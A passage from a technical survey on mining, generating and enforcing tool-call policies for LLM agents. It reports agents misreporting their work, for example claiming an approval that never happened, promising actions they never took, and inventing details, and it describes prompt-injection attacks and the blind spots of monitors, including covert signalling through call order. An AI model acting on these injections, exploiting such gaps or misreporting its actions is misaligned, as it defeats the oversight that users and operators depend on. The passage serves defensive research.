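| `send_confirmation` | `get_order` (1) |

This table is already an automaton. Each row is a state, each entry is a transition, and a session may end in any state. In process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs, such a table is called a directly-follows graph.

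The machine accepts all four sessions. It also accepts `authenticate, get_order, refund, send_confirmation`, which is a refund without approval, even though every recorded session obeyed the approval rule. It does so because each pair of neighbouring calls occurs in the log, and its state after `get_order` doesn't show whether an approval came earlier. The hand-written automaton for the approval rule avoids this error because its states record whether an approval has occurred.

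No recorded agent read two orders in a row, so the machine rejects `authenticate, get_order, get_order, approve, refund, send_confirmation`, a legitimate session in which a customer asks about two orders and returns one item. More recordings would probably fix this wrong rejection, but they can't fix the wrong acceptance because new sessions only add pairs to the table.

*LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) also defines a looser relation, which holds when one call comes after another, however many calls come between them. A check based on this relation would miss the unapproved refund too, because every pair of calls in that session also occurs in the same order in the kettle session.

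The table is also weak evidence about which calls depend on each other. Some miners treat two activities as independent if each sometimes directly follows the other. They would therefore treat `get_order` and `approve` as independent here, although the agent always reads an order before it first requests approval. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) shows that such a conclusion comes from the miner's rule, and that no calculation on the table can certify it.

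### Automata from twelve datasets

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built machines of this kind from successful and failed agent runs in twelve public datasets, which include customer service, coding and web tasks. Their method first arranges the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until their events differ. It then merges all points reached by the same type of event, so the machine has one state per type of event plus a start state. Finally, it removes any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only transition out of its state. This last step would leave the refund machine unchanged.

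The machines had between 7 and 43 states. On held-out runs, they could follow at least 99.7% of the events on average, and they rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled events. They were worse at detecting a missing step. When the researchers deleted one event from a τ²-bench run, the machine rejected 80% of the altered runs in retail, 77% in airline and 61% in telecom. This weakness matters most for a policy because a skipped approval is a missing step. The retail data also record every tool result as the same type of event, so once a result arrives, the machine's state no longer shows even which tool the agent called.

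#### Predicting failures

Cho and colleagues measured failure prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Checking whether a run fitted the machine predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. In τ²-bench, machines built separately from successful and failed runs were identical.

The frequencies were more informative. The researchers trained a classifier on labelled runs, using how often each run visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred and how improbable its steps were. On held-out runs from eight real datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, with the best result in telecom. Some of this accuracy doesn't depend on the automaton. For the coding agent SWE-agent, a simpler classifier reached 0.793 from general statistics about the sequence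 of events and 0.813 with the features for each state.

#### Predicting the next step

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini predicted an agent's next event using either statistics from the machine or typical workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that learns only from successful runs. The machine's statistics gave better predictions on all eight datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

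The format of the statistics strongly affected accuracy. In retail, a short list of likely next events and common continuations led to 65.1% correct predictions, while a description of the whole machine led to 52.2%. Agent Workflow Memory reached 52.9%. The researchers chose the short format using the retail data, so the other seven datasets are a fairer test. For predicting one step ahead, the machine is practically equivalent to a table of neighbouring pairs like the one for the refund agent.

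### Grouping raw actions into events

Every miner needs a list of event types. Tool names are an obvious choice for the refund agent, but an agent that writes shell commands may never write the same command twice.

In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the responses it gets. The model then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels each step of each run. The Alergia algorithm uses the labelled runs to learn a Markov chain, which is an automaton with a probability on each transition.

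Alergia merges two points in the tree of runs only if similar events follow them. With enough data, it could therefore learn the approval rule from sessions like the shop's. In those sessions, `get_order` always leads to `refund` after an approval and never before one, so the algorithm could keep separate `get_order` states for the two cases.

The researchers tried ATLAS on a security-testing agent, with 20 runs on each of 12 test machines. In the chain for one scenario, the agent finished immediately after finding what it needed in only 30% of cases, and otherwise kept exploring. The chains also helped guide weaker models. A small model completed 1 of 60 runs by itself and 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one step at a time. These runs used the same test machines that the chains came from, so they don't show whether the strategies transfer to new tasks.

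*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar method for conversations. A language model writes a shared list of activities, such as asking for confirmation, and assigns each reply to one of them, so that replies that do the same thing in different words count as the same event.

The grouping limits what any miner can learn afterwards:

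- If granted and refused approvals are the same event, no miner can discover that a refund needs a granted one.
- If `get_order` and `approve` both count as "check the order", the approval rule disappears completely.
- If every refund amount is a separate event, few sessions share any events, and the miner has hardly any patterns to find.

A good fit doesn't prove that the grouping is right. In tests by Cho and colleagues, the machines followed at least 99.9% of the events at every level of detail. But in τ²-bench, the coarsest level, which records only who produced each message, lowered the AUROC for failures by at least 0.05. For ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave open whether a useful model should cover all behaviour coarsely or part of it in detail.

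### Mining temporal formulas

A formula can state the approval rule directly, so a miner could search for formulas instead of automata. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) defines the standard task as taking a set of good and bad traces and finding the smallest formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. Size matters because a long formula could just list the differences between the traces.

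Suppose the shop labels its four sessions as good and adds the unapproved refund as a bad one. The weak approval rule fits all five labels, but so does the smaller formula `not X X refund`, which only means that the third call isn't a refund. To rule it out, the shop would need another bad session, for example one in which the agent reads the order twice and then issues a refund without approval.

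Without any bad traces, the smallest formula that fits is `true`, which allows everything. Neider and Roy describe one remedy, which is to look for a formula that fits the traces, with no stricter formula within the size limit that also fits. This can turn habits into rules. In the shop's log, a confirmation comes immediately after every refund, so the miner would reject `G(refund -> F confirm)` because `G(refund -> X confirm)` is the same size, also fits and is stricter. A monitor enforcing the stricter rule would stop an agent from looking up another order between the refund and the confirmation email.

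Other miners tolerate some wrong labels, or fill in the gaps in a template the user supplies, such as `G(? -> X ?)`. Large formulas are still hard to learn in practice. According to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), a leading tool, Scarlet, can't reliably learn formulas with more than 15 parts.

#### Formulas with changing data

Ordinary LTLf miners work with true-or-false events, so they can't find that a refund increases a running total. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) first search for functions that explain how the values in a trace change, such as "add 1". They then mine formulas that can refer to these changes and compare values.

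One example is a game in which a player must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. From two successful and two failed games, the miner correctly learned that the player must reach the goal, but its safety rule was "never move up". A player that followed this rule walked into a hole. Adding that failure to the examples produced a rule to avoid two of the three holes, and adding another fall produced a rule to avoid all three. The final rule compares the player's position with those of the holes, so it also works on boards with a different layout.

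Kouteili and colleagues tested their miner on simple games, and Neider and Roy's survey describes no tests of formula miners on language-model agents. Most of the evidence from such agents is about learning automata and graphs, so it isn't clear how well formula miners would handle the agents' longer and messier traces.

### Frequent violations

The main objection to using a mined model as a policy is:

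1. A log shows what agents did, not what the shop allows.
2. Agents commonly break some rules, even in runs that end with the right result.
3. Without further information, a miner treats frequent patterns as normal.
4. Therefore, a miner may make a frequent violation part of the specification.

A finding cited by Xiao and colleagues supports the second premise. In 83% of successful Claude runs, AgentPex detected a violation of a procedural rule (*Willful Disobedience* (2026)). AgentPex extracts its rules from the agent's instructions rather than its behaviour. If most recorded agents skipped the confirmation email, a policy mined from their runs would allow skipping it, and might even block an agent that sent one. Another problem with the refund machine is that it allowed a violation that never occurred in the log.

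Logs also don't show why one call came before another. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which turns agent traces into reusable workflows, checks whether a later call uses a value from an earlier result. This helps separate real dependencies from habitual ordering, but a miner that relied on it alone would miss the approval rule. `refund` takes an order number and an amount, neither of which comes from the result of `approve`, so the approval would look unnecessary.

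#### Labelled failures

A miner can use labels to decide which patterns to exclude, but most datasets only label whether the agent completed its task. A corrupt success, such as a correct refund issued without approval, is then labeled as a good trace, so the mined specification has to allow it. A miner that tolerates some wrong labels doesn't help much if the violation is common. The shop would need labels for compliance, and producing them requires either a specification or a person who knows the rules.

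Attacks are easier to label, because a benchmark's authors know which goals they planted. Xiao and colleagues used this to learn ContrAgent contracts from recorded AgentDojo attacks. The contracts cover the recipients that attackers used, the unsafe actions and the injected text. The success rate of attacks, pooled over 22 models, was:

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 18.0% |
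| Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks | 5.3% |
| Contracts learned from attack traces | 1.7% |

The researchers tested the learned contracts only on the attacks they were mined from. The 1.7% therefore shows that contracts can describe known attacks, not that they would stop new ones. For example, a rule that blocks a particular recipient does nothing once the attacker uses another address. The 5.3% is better evidence of protection, although those contracts used the benchmark's reference solutions to determine which targets were legitimate for each task.

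#### Human review

A person can also supply the judgement that the log lacks. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the miner chooses traces for a teacher to label and asks questions in plain language. It identified every formula in its benchmark with few queries. For the refund agent, such a miner could show a manager the session without an approval and ask whether it is acceptable. A single answer would settle whether approval is required, which thousands of compliant sessions can't do. But the method hasn't yet been tested with human users, who may give wrong or inconsistent answers.

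#### Flagging anomalies

The shop could also use the mined machine only to flag unusual sessions, and leave permissions to hand-written rules. The customer with two orders would then cause an unnecessary review instead of a failed refund. The machine would still not flag the unapproved refund, but the hand-written approval rule would block it.

This use relies less on the mined model, but the warnings still have to be informative. Cho and colleagues built a simple monitor that flags a SWE-agent run if it keeps returning to the same states. On average, it raised the alarm about a third of the way through, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been right almost as often. Ranking runs by risk a quarter of the way through gave an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than guessing but would still leave staff with many false alarms.

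## What a specification can and cannot say about an open-ended task

The refund agent does one job, so the shop can write its rules once. A personal assistant may have access to someone's email, files and bank account, and its user may ask for almost anything. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that fixed rules don't work for such an agent. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool called `send_money`. The assistant should call it when a user asks to refund the person who sent money last week, but the same call would be theft if the user had only asked for a summary of the inbox.

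### The argument against fixed policies

The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a call is proper depends on the user's request.
2. Nobody knows a general assistant's requests in advance.
3. A fixed policy gives the same verdict on a trace, whatever the user requested.
4. Therefore, a fixed policy either permits harmful calls or blocks wanted ones.

Let *G*(*r*) be the set of traces that are proper for request *r*, and let *A* be the set that the fixed policy allows. If the policy must never block wanted work, *A* has to contain *G*(*r*) for every possible request. The agent may then do anything during an inbox summary that would be proper for some other request, including paying people. If the policy must never permit harm, *A* can contain only traces that are proper for every request, which leaves the agent almost nothing to do.

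Whether a `send_money` call is right depends on the user's request, but some calls are wrong whatever the user wants. For these, Anthropic lets administrators set deny rules in Claude Code that block an action "regardless of user intent" and that no other setting can override. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, similarly lets a company, a developer and a user each write generic rules that hold for all tasks, in an order of priority. It applies these rules before the current task's policy, so that policy can't restore a call they forbid. The shop's $42 cap could be one of these generic rules.

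Some permissions also depend very little on the request. Anthropic always allows Claude Code to use a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything, such as file search. Adding a web browser to such a list would be riskier, because the address of a page can carry private data to whoever runs the server.

Unpredictable requests are a much smaller problem for the refund agent than for general assistants. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that ordinary access control may be enough for agents with a limited purpose. But the refund agent still has a small version of the problem, because the approval rule allows it to refund the lamp when the customer asked about the kettle.

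The conclusion also leaves out two options. A fixed policy can have the agent ask the user before any payment. This works only if users read the questions, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A fixed policy can also depend on where data comes from instead of on the task, as Fides does. The rule "untrusted text must not determine who gets paid" makes sense for both refunds and inbox summaries. Tiffany and colleagues object that such systems require someone to label every data source, and that they still approve harmful calls caused by the agent's own mistakes.

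The argument is therefore strongest for tool calls that are necessary for some requests but harmful for others. Fixed rules can still set outer limits for every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine such rules with generated ones and to require confirmation for risky actions such as unlocking a door.

### Conseca's policy for each request

In Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and what they call trusted context, information that the developer believes no attacker can alter. In their prototype for a Linux computer, trusted context includes email addresses, the names of files and folders, and the date, but not the contents of any email or file.

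In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. In simplified form, the resulting policy is:

```
send_email     allowed if the sender is alice,
               the recipient is at work.com and
               the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email   never allowed
```

Each rule also has a written reason, which a person can review. Ordinary code checks the agent's calls against the rules, and the agent receives the reason when a check fails. The prototype writes its tests as text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. A pattern that only requires `@work.com` to appear somewhere in an address also accepts `bob@work.com.example.net`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest simpler tests, such as whether the address ends with certain text.

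More trusted context allows a tighter policy. If the context includes the address of Alice's team, the policy can allow messages to that address alone instead of to the whole company. But every addition could give attackers another place to insert instructions, because even an email address can contain them.

The researchers wrote 20 file and email tasks and ran each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They also planted an email from an employee that told the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

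| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped improper forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: nothing that changes data | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The table illustrates the dilemma well, but it doesn't measure how good a fixed policy can be. Every task required changing some data, so the strict policy was bound to score zero, and a security engineer could probably write a better fixed policy than either extreme.

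Google now offers this kind of protection in its coding agent. A setting described in *Gemini CLI configuration* has a language model generate tool policies from the user's prompt and enforce them, but it is off by default. Google also lets Chrome's browsing agent interact only with websites relevant to the task.

Conseca doesn't work well for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The model that writes the policy isn't given the email, so it can't determine which tool calls the tasks will need.

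### Sapien and the to-do list

Sapien's policy generator receives only the request and the tools' documentation, which is even less than Conseca's receives. It can write policies from so little because they can refer to the results of calls that the agent hasn't made yet. For the refund to last week's sender, the policy can require the recipient and amount to match a recent transaction, although the generator is never given the transactions. An attacker may be able to plant a false transaction but can't change that requirement.

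Tiffany and colleagues defend using one language model to restrict another, which may seem circular. They argue that the generator, the model that writes the policy, reads nothing an attacker has written, and that translating a request into a policy is a short, well-defined job, whereas the agent may drift from its goal over dozens of steps. The generator can still misunderstand the request or make a mistake in the policy.

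Suppose Bob asks his assistant to do the tasks on his to-do list at `todo.io/bob`. Sapien first generates this policy:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)

gen_todo:  return "Do these tasks: " + todo.result
```

At this point, the agent may fetch Bob's list and do nothing else. `defer` marks a part of the policy that Sapien will write later. Without `defer`, the policy would have to allow every tool after the fetch, because the list could contain any task.

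The page turns out to list two tasks, which are to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`. The agent now asks Sapien to fill in the missing part. `gen_todo` turns the stored page into a new request, and the generator writes a policy for it, which might be:

```
   ( (read_email@emails)*
     . forward_email(to="accounting@corp.com",
                     email_id=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice)) )
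|| ( read_file(path="notes.md")@notes
     . send_email(to="alice@corp.com",
                  body=PREDICATE(is_faithful_summary)) )
```

The agent can work on the two tasks in any order but can send only two messages, one to each address. `is_acme_invoice` is ordinary code that checks whether the agent has read the email and whether the email came from Acme.

Ordinary code can't decide whether an email is a faithful summary, so `is_faithful_summary` asks a language model for a yes-or-no answer. The model receives the document and the proposed email but not the rest of the agent's history. A sentence hidden in `notes.md` might trick it into wrongly answering yes. Even then, the agent could send only one email, and only to Alice, because a yes from the model can't permit a call that the rest of the policy forbids.

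Filling in the deferred part exposes the generator to a web page, which seems to defeat the purpose of isolating it. Tiffany and colleagues argue that Bob has delegated his request to the page, as if he had pasted its text into the prompt. An attacker who can edit the page could then add "pay Eve $500" as another task, without needing a clever injection. The argument depends on Bob knowing who can edit the page, and people probably check that less carefully than what they type themselves.

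The delegation stays limited to the page Bob named. If the agent reads a hostile email while looking for the invoice, the email can't add anything to the policy. In Progent, by contrast, anything the agent reads may lead the model to propose new permissions, so the protection depends on whoever approves them.

### Sapien's results with a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with two of Google's models (Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and two of Anthropic's (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). In each run, the same model acted as the agent and wrote the policy. The tests used AgentDojo's 97 short tasks and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools. Because of the cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all of Toolathlon, and the other three ran a random sample of 20 tasks. No agent could use Toolathlon's tool for running arbitrary Python.

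The researchers compared Sapien with having no policy and with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model, and up to two fewer with a tool list. On the Toolathlon sample, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent and could make it propose any call. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check by a model would pass, and that any deferred part of the policy based on text an attacker could influence would permit every tool. They counted an attack as ruled out only if the policy allowed no sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Some cases were easy to decide, such as when the policy forbade a tool that the attack needed.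 For others, a second agent searched for a permitted sequence that achieved the goal, and the researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

| Attacks ruled out | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon sample, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| All of Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Tool lists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at the tools and data that each task uses, so these attacks are a better test of the more detailed rules. Each model faced only 40 attacks in the sample, so the differences between models are uncertain.

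The tool lists are also weaker than Conseca's policies, which can restrict arguments. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of Sapien's advantage comes from tracking earlier calls and how much from checking arguments at all.

The main drawback was that tasks took longer. An average AgentDojo task took 12 to 62 seconds without a policy, depending on the model, and 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, mostly because writing the policy took time. On Toolathlon, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

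### Why Sapien's policies block good work

Keeping the generator away from the user's data protects it from attackers, but it also means that the policies it writes can be wrong about what the data look like. In one task, the policy tested for the "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the test failed. In another, the user wanted to change a standing order for rent, but the bank had recorded it as a one-time payment, and the model that checked the change rejected it. Some policies also left out a lookup tool that the agent needed.

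The agent sees the policy and receives an explanation when Sapien blocks a call, so it can try another way. On Toolathlon, it got past 84% of the blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 blocked ones, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a blocked call failed. The blocked call was usually the change the user had requested, such as updating a payment, and the agent had no other way to make it.

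A coarser policy can be stricter than a finer one. One AgentDojo task is to carry out a to-do list that arrives by email, and completing it requires a reply. The model that wrote the tool list withheld `send_email` because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything and the tool could leak data. Sapien deferred that part of the policy and later allowed a reply only to the sender.

### What stays out of reach

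Tighter rules written in Sapien's language could have stopped only a small share of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 2% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. In 82% of these attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, recognizing the harm required judging meaning, usually the meaning of text that the agent wrote. The remaining 16% on AgentDojo misused tools meant for reading, for example to visit a web address that the attacker had chosen. Some of the attacks that depend on meaning would probably fail in practice, because the test assumed that attackers fool every check judged by a model.

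ContrAgent has similar gaps, though it doesn't generate its rules for each request. Xiao and colleagues wrote a set of AgentDojo contracts without knowledge of the attacks. These contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's result but not in the user's message. They block a call that changes something if its target is untrusted and isn't one of the task's legitimate targets. In a replay of recorded runs, the contracts reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer task when there was no attack.

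Unlike Conseca and Sapien, these contracts didn't have to infer the legitimate targets from the request. Of the attacks they still missed, 18% used malicious calls whose argument values were all legitimate, and the rest involved no malicious call.

Xiao and colleagues found the same boundary on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions, 301 of them unsafe. Using contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks, ContrAgent caught 87.0% of the unsafe sessions, and 97.0% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe. They describe the sessions it missed as "semantic rather than procedural". AgentAuditor, which has a language model judge each session using remembered cases, scored better overall.

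The email to Alice can satisfy every deterministic rule and still misrepresent `notes.md`. In one of the Toolathlon attacks, the user asks the agent to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, so only someone who compares the text with the feedback can detect the change. A policy could require the agent to copy certain facts exactly, but a summary has to leave things out, and whether an omission is misleading depends on the reader.

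An agent can do harm through its final answer to Bob, which a policy on tool calls doesn't cover because the answer isn't a tool call. A single AgentDojo attack, whose only goal is to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's text from the attacks Progent is meant to prevent. A monitor can inspect the reply before the user sees it, as Microsoft's specification allows, but it then has to judge whether the text is true, which is as hard as judging the summary.

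**Failure to finish.** A hostile sentence in an email might make the agent stop after reading Bob's list. This would break no rule, because Sapien lets the agent stop at any point. Another monitor could reject the task as unfinished, but it couldn't make a hijacked agent finish it.

**Vague requests.** If a user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien generates a broad policy, because many actions could fit the request. If Alice asks the agent to reply to Bob and her inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, one of whom is an attacker, the policy allows a reply to either. A more expressive policy language wouldn't help, because the words of the request don't determine *G*(*r*). Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting such ambiguities and asking the user about them before writing the policy. A clear request can also be mistaken. If the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy correctly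 allows the agent to delete it.

Even when every tool and argument is legitimate, an attacker can influence which of the permitted options the agent picks. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make an agent favor one product among several valid ones, because the task needs the same permission as the attack. A hijacked agent could also leak information through the order of permitted calls, for instance by forwarding the invoice before emailing Alice to signal "yes" and afterward to signal "no". Fixing the order would prevent that, but the agent could still signal through the time between calls. More precise rules help only when the request gives a reason to exclude an option. For example, a rule can block a refund on the lamp when the customer asked for one on the kettle, but a request for a good hotel gives no reason to exclude one that the attacker owns.

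## How often agents break their rules

A monitor is worth using only if the agent would otherwise break rules that matter. Published violation rates range from 2% of all runs to more than 80% of successful runs. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count, which rules they check and who judges violations.

### Ten runs and three rates

Suppose the shop records ten sessions of the refund agent running without a monitor and checks them in two ways. A formal checker replays the tool calls against the approval rule. A language-model judge checks the full transcripts, including the conversation, for violations of the whole refund policy.

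| Run | Calls | What happened | Right result | Checker finds | Judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5 each | A proper refund | yes | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | 2 | An answer about a parcel | yes | nothing | nothing |
| 5 | 2 | The agent gives up before requesting approval | no | nothing | nothing |
| 6 | 4 | A refund without approval | yes | 1 call | 1 call |
| 7 | 4 | The same, but the agent tells the customer it was approved | yes | 1 call | nothing |
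| 8 | 5 | A proper refund, but the agent guesses why the kettle cracked | yes | nothing | 1 statement |
| 9 | 9 | Three refunds for one order, all without approval | no | 3 calls | 3 calls |
| 10 | 9 | Proper refunds for two orders | yes | nothing | 1 call |

The same ten runs produce these rates:

| | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Per run | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
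| Per successful run | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The checker can't detect the forbidden guess in run 8 because it reads only tool calls. The judge catches the guess, but it misses the violation in run 7 by accepting the agent's false statement, and it wrongly flags the second refund in run 10. The agent broke the policy in four runs and the judge flagged four, so the judge's violation rate per run is correct even though two of its ten verdicts are wrong.

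Some studies also report corrupt successes as a share of all runs, which here would be 20% by the checker's count instead of 25%. Others require an agent to follow the rules on all of several attempts. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of being clean, about 66% of tasks would be clean on all four of four attempts.

### Talking to the customer while calling a tool

The 83% figure for Claude comes from AgentPex, a tool that uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judge recorded runs against them. *Willful Disobedience* applies it to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, models from 2024 and 2025. The figure is based on 58 Claude runs that got full marks from the benchmark, 48 of which contained at least one violation.

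AgentPex recorded 723 violations by Claude. In 449 of them, Claude broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

In one of the fully rewarded runs, a customer with seven flight reservations asks Claude to cancel two that overlap with others, and Claude cancels the right ones. AgentPex flags four messages for combining text with a tool call. It also flags four remarks as subjective or too polite, such as that the itinerary "now makes more sense". Finally, it flags Claude for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, a step that comes from a plan AgentPex generated for the task, not from a rule it extracted from the policy.

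Some violations were much more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without the required authentication, which neither of the other models did. Yet o4-mini had the best average score of the three on workflow rules, because Claude and GPT-4.1 lost more points for other violations.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of the rule about text and tool calls more directly. They rescored 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs by four models from 2025 with ContrAgent's library of 37 rules. A task counted as a success only if the agent got the right result in all four attempts and never broke a rule. Claude 3.7's scores were:

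| | Right result four times | Also no violations | Also no violations, ignoring the rule on text and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

Claude broke this rule in between 97% and 99% of its successful runs. Leaving the rule out of the scoring moves Claude from last place to first in retail, since no other model got the right result four times on more than 52.6% of tasks. Claude's remaining losses in airline and telecom come from other rules. The other models had weaknesses too. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, for example, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

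The rule against messaging the user in the same turn as a tool call has a purpose. An agent that writes "your refund is on its way" alongside the refund call makes a promise before it knows whether the payment went through. But a rate that counts any violation gives this the same weight as refunding the wrong customer. *Willful Disobedience* suggests that policies should separate mandatory rules from advice. In 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which is a violation even when the answer is right.

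### False statements and missing disclosures

Many policies also restrict what the agent says. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all from 2025, on the retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench. GPT-5 also served as the judge. To pass, an agent had to do all of the following:

- take only actions that the policy allows;
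- describe the policy correctly;
- report data from its tools correctly;
- claim only actions that it had really taken;
- respect the customer's stated wishes;
- answer every direct question or explain why it couldn't.

Many runs that τ-bench counts as successes failed at least one of these tests:

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% |

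The extra tests reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi in retail. Mistral got the right result in 68% of runs and Kimi in 61%, but when runs also had to pass all six tests, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

The researchers then read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand. Actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. Most of the others were false or misleading statements. For instance, Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action the customer had agreed to and then didn't make the tool call. A monitor that checks only tool calls would miss most of these errors.

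*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules about disclosure in regulated industries. In one example, a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment. If the bank requires written confirmation, a US regulation obliges it to tell the customer so and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly but omit this disclosure, and the final database will look the same as if the agent had made it.

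CXBench has 120 such tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Seven models produced 840 runs. They got the right result in 69.3%, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. Corrupt successes therefore made up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of successful ones. Four of the models show the range:

| | Right result | Right result and process | Corrupt share of successes |
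|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 96% |

A run fails if the agent misses any requirement, however minor. The choice of requirements can also change the result greatly. CXBench's software normally submits a form only after the customer has confirmed its contents. When Yu and colleagues scored GPT-5.4 in a mode where the agent submits forms itself, the share of fully successful runs fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Without the checks that concerned only the method of submission, the share was 18.3%.

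### Forbidden calls in LeanGuard's tests

Sankar and colleagues found much lower rates by counting only calls that break a formal rule. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, without a guard, once on each of 278 τ²-bench tasks. They then replayed the 1,390 runs through LeanGuard's rules. At least 33 forbidden calls, spread across 28 runs (2.0%), had gone through and changed data. A language-model judge that compared the agents' calls with the full written policies flagged 9.7% of the runs it could evaluate.

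LeanGuard sorts forbidden calls into five categories. The table below also shows the calls it stopped in 2,780 runs with enforcement on:

| Category | Example for the refund agent | Unguarded calls | Of these, changed data | Stopped with enforcement on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | The call has no amount. | 312 | 0 | 551 |
| State incompatibility | The order hasn't arrived yet. | 36 | 14 | 157 |
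| Temporal incompatibility | The agent never opened the order. | 187 | 17 | 411 |
| Authorization failure | The customer hasn't agreed to the refund. | 13 | 0 | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | The amount is over $42. | 40 | 3 | 313 |

A call can belong to several categories. The last column covers twice as many runs as the others and includes repeated attempts at the same call, so its totals can't be compared directly with the unguarded totals.

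But the jump in authorization failures is too large for those differences to explain. When LeanGuard is on, it requires a record that the customer confirmed each change, and 338 of the calls it stopped lacked one. The unguarded runs contain no such records, so the replay couldn't check consent. The 2.0% is therefore a lower bound, and the true rate may be much higher.

Most of the forbidden calls in unguarded runs changed nothing. With enforcement on, nearly all the invalid calls came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's phone, which they can't operate. The 2.0% is closer to how often agents do damage than a rate that includes such attempts, which measures how often they are confused.

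A strict policy can also make ordinary work count as a violation. Sankar and colleagues tested the same models on DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, under a policy that gave the agents no permission to change anything. In six of the benchmark's domains, 76% of the unguarded runs without an attack contained a call that the policy forbids. Many of the tasks required a booking, a trade or an email, so the agents could hardly have completed them without breaking the policy.

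### When the judge is wrong

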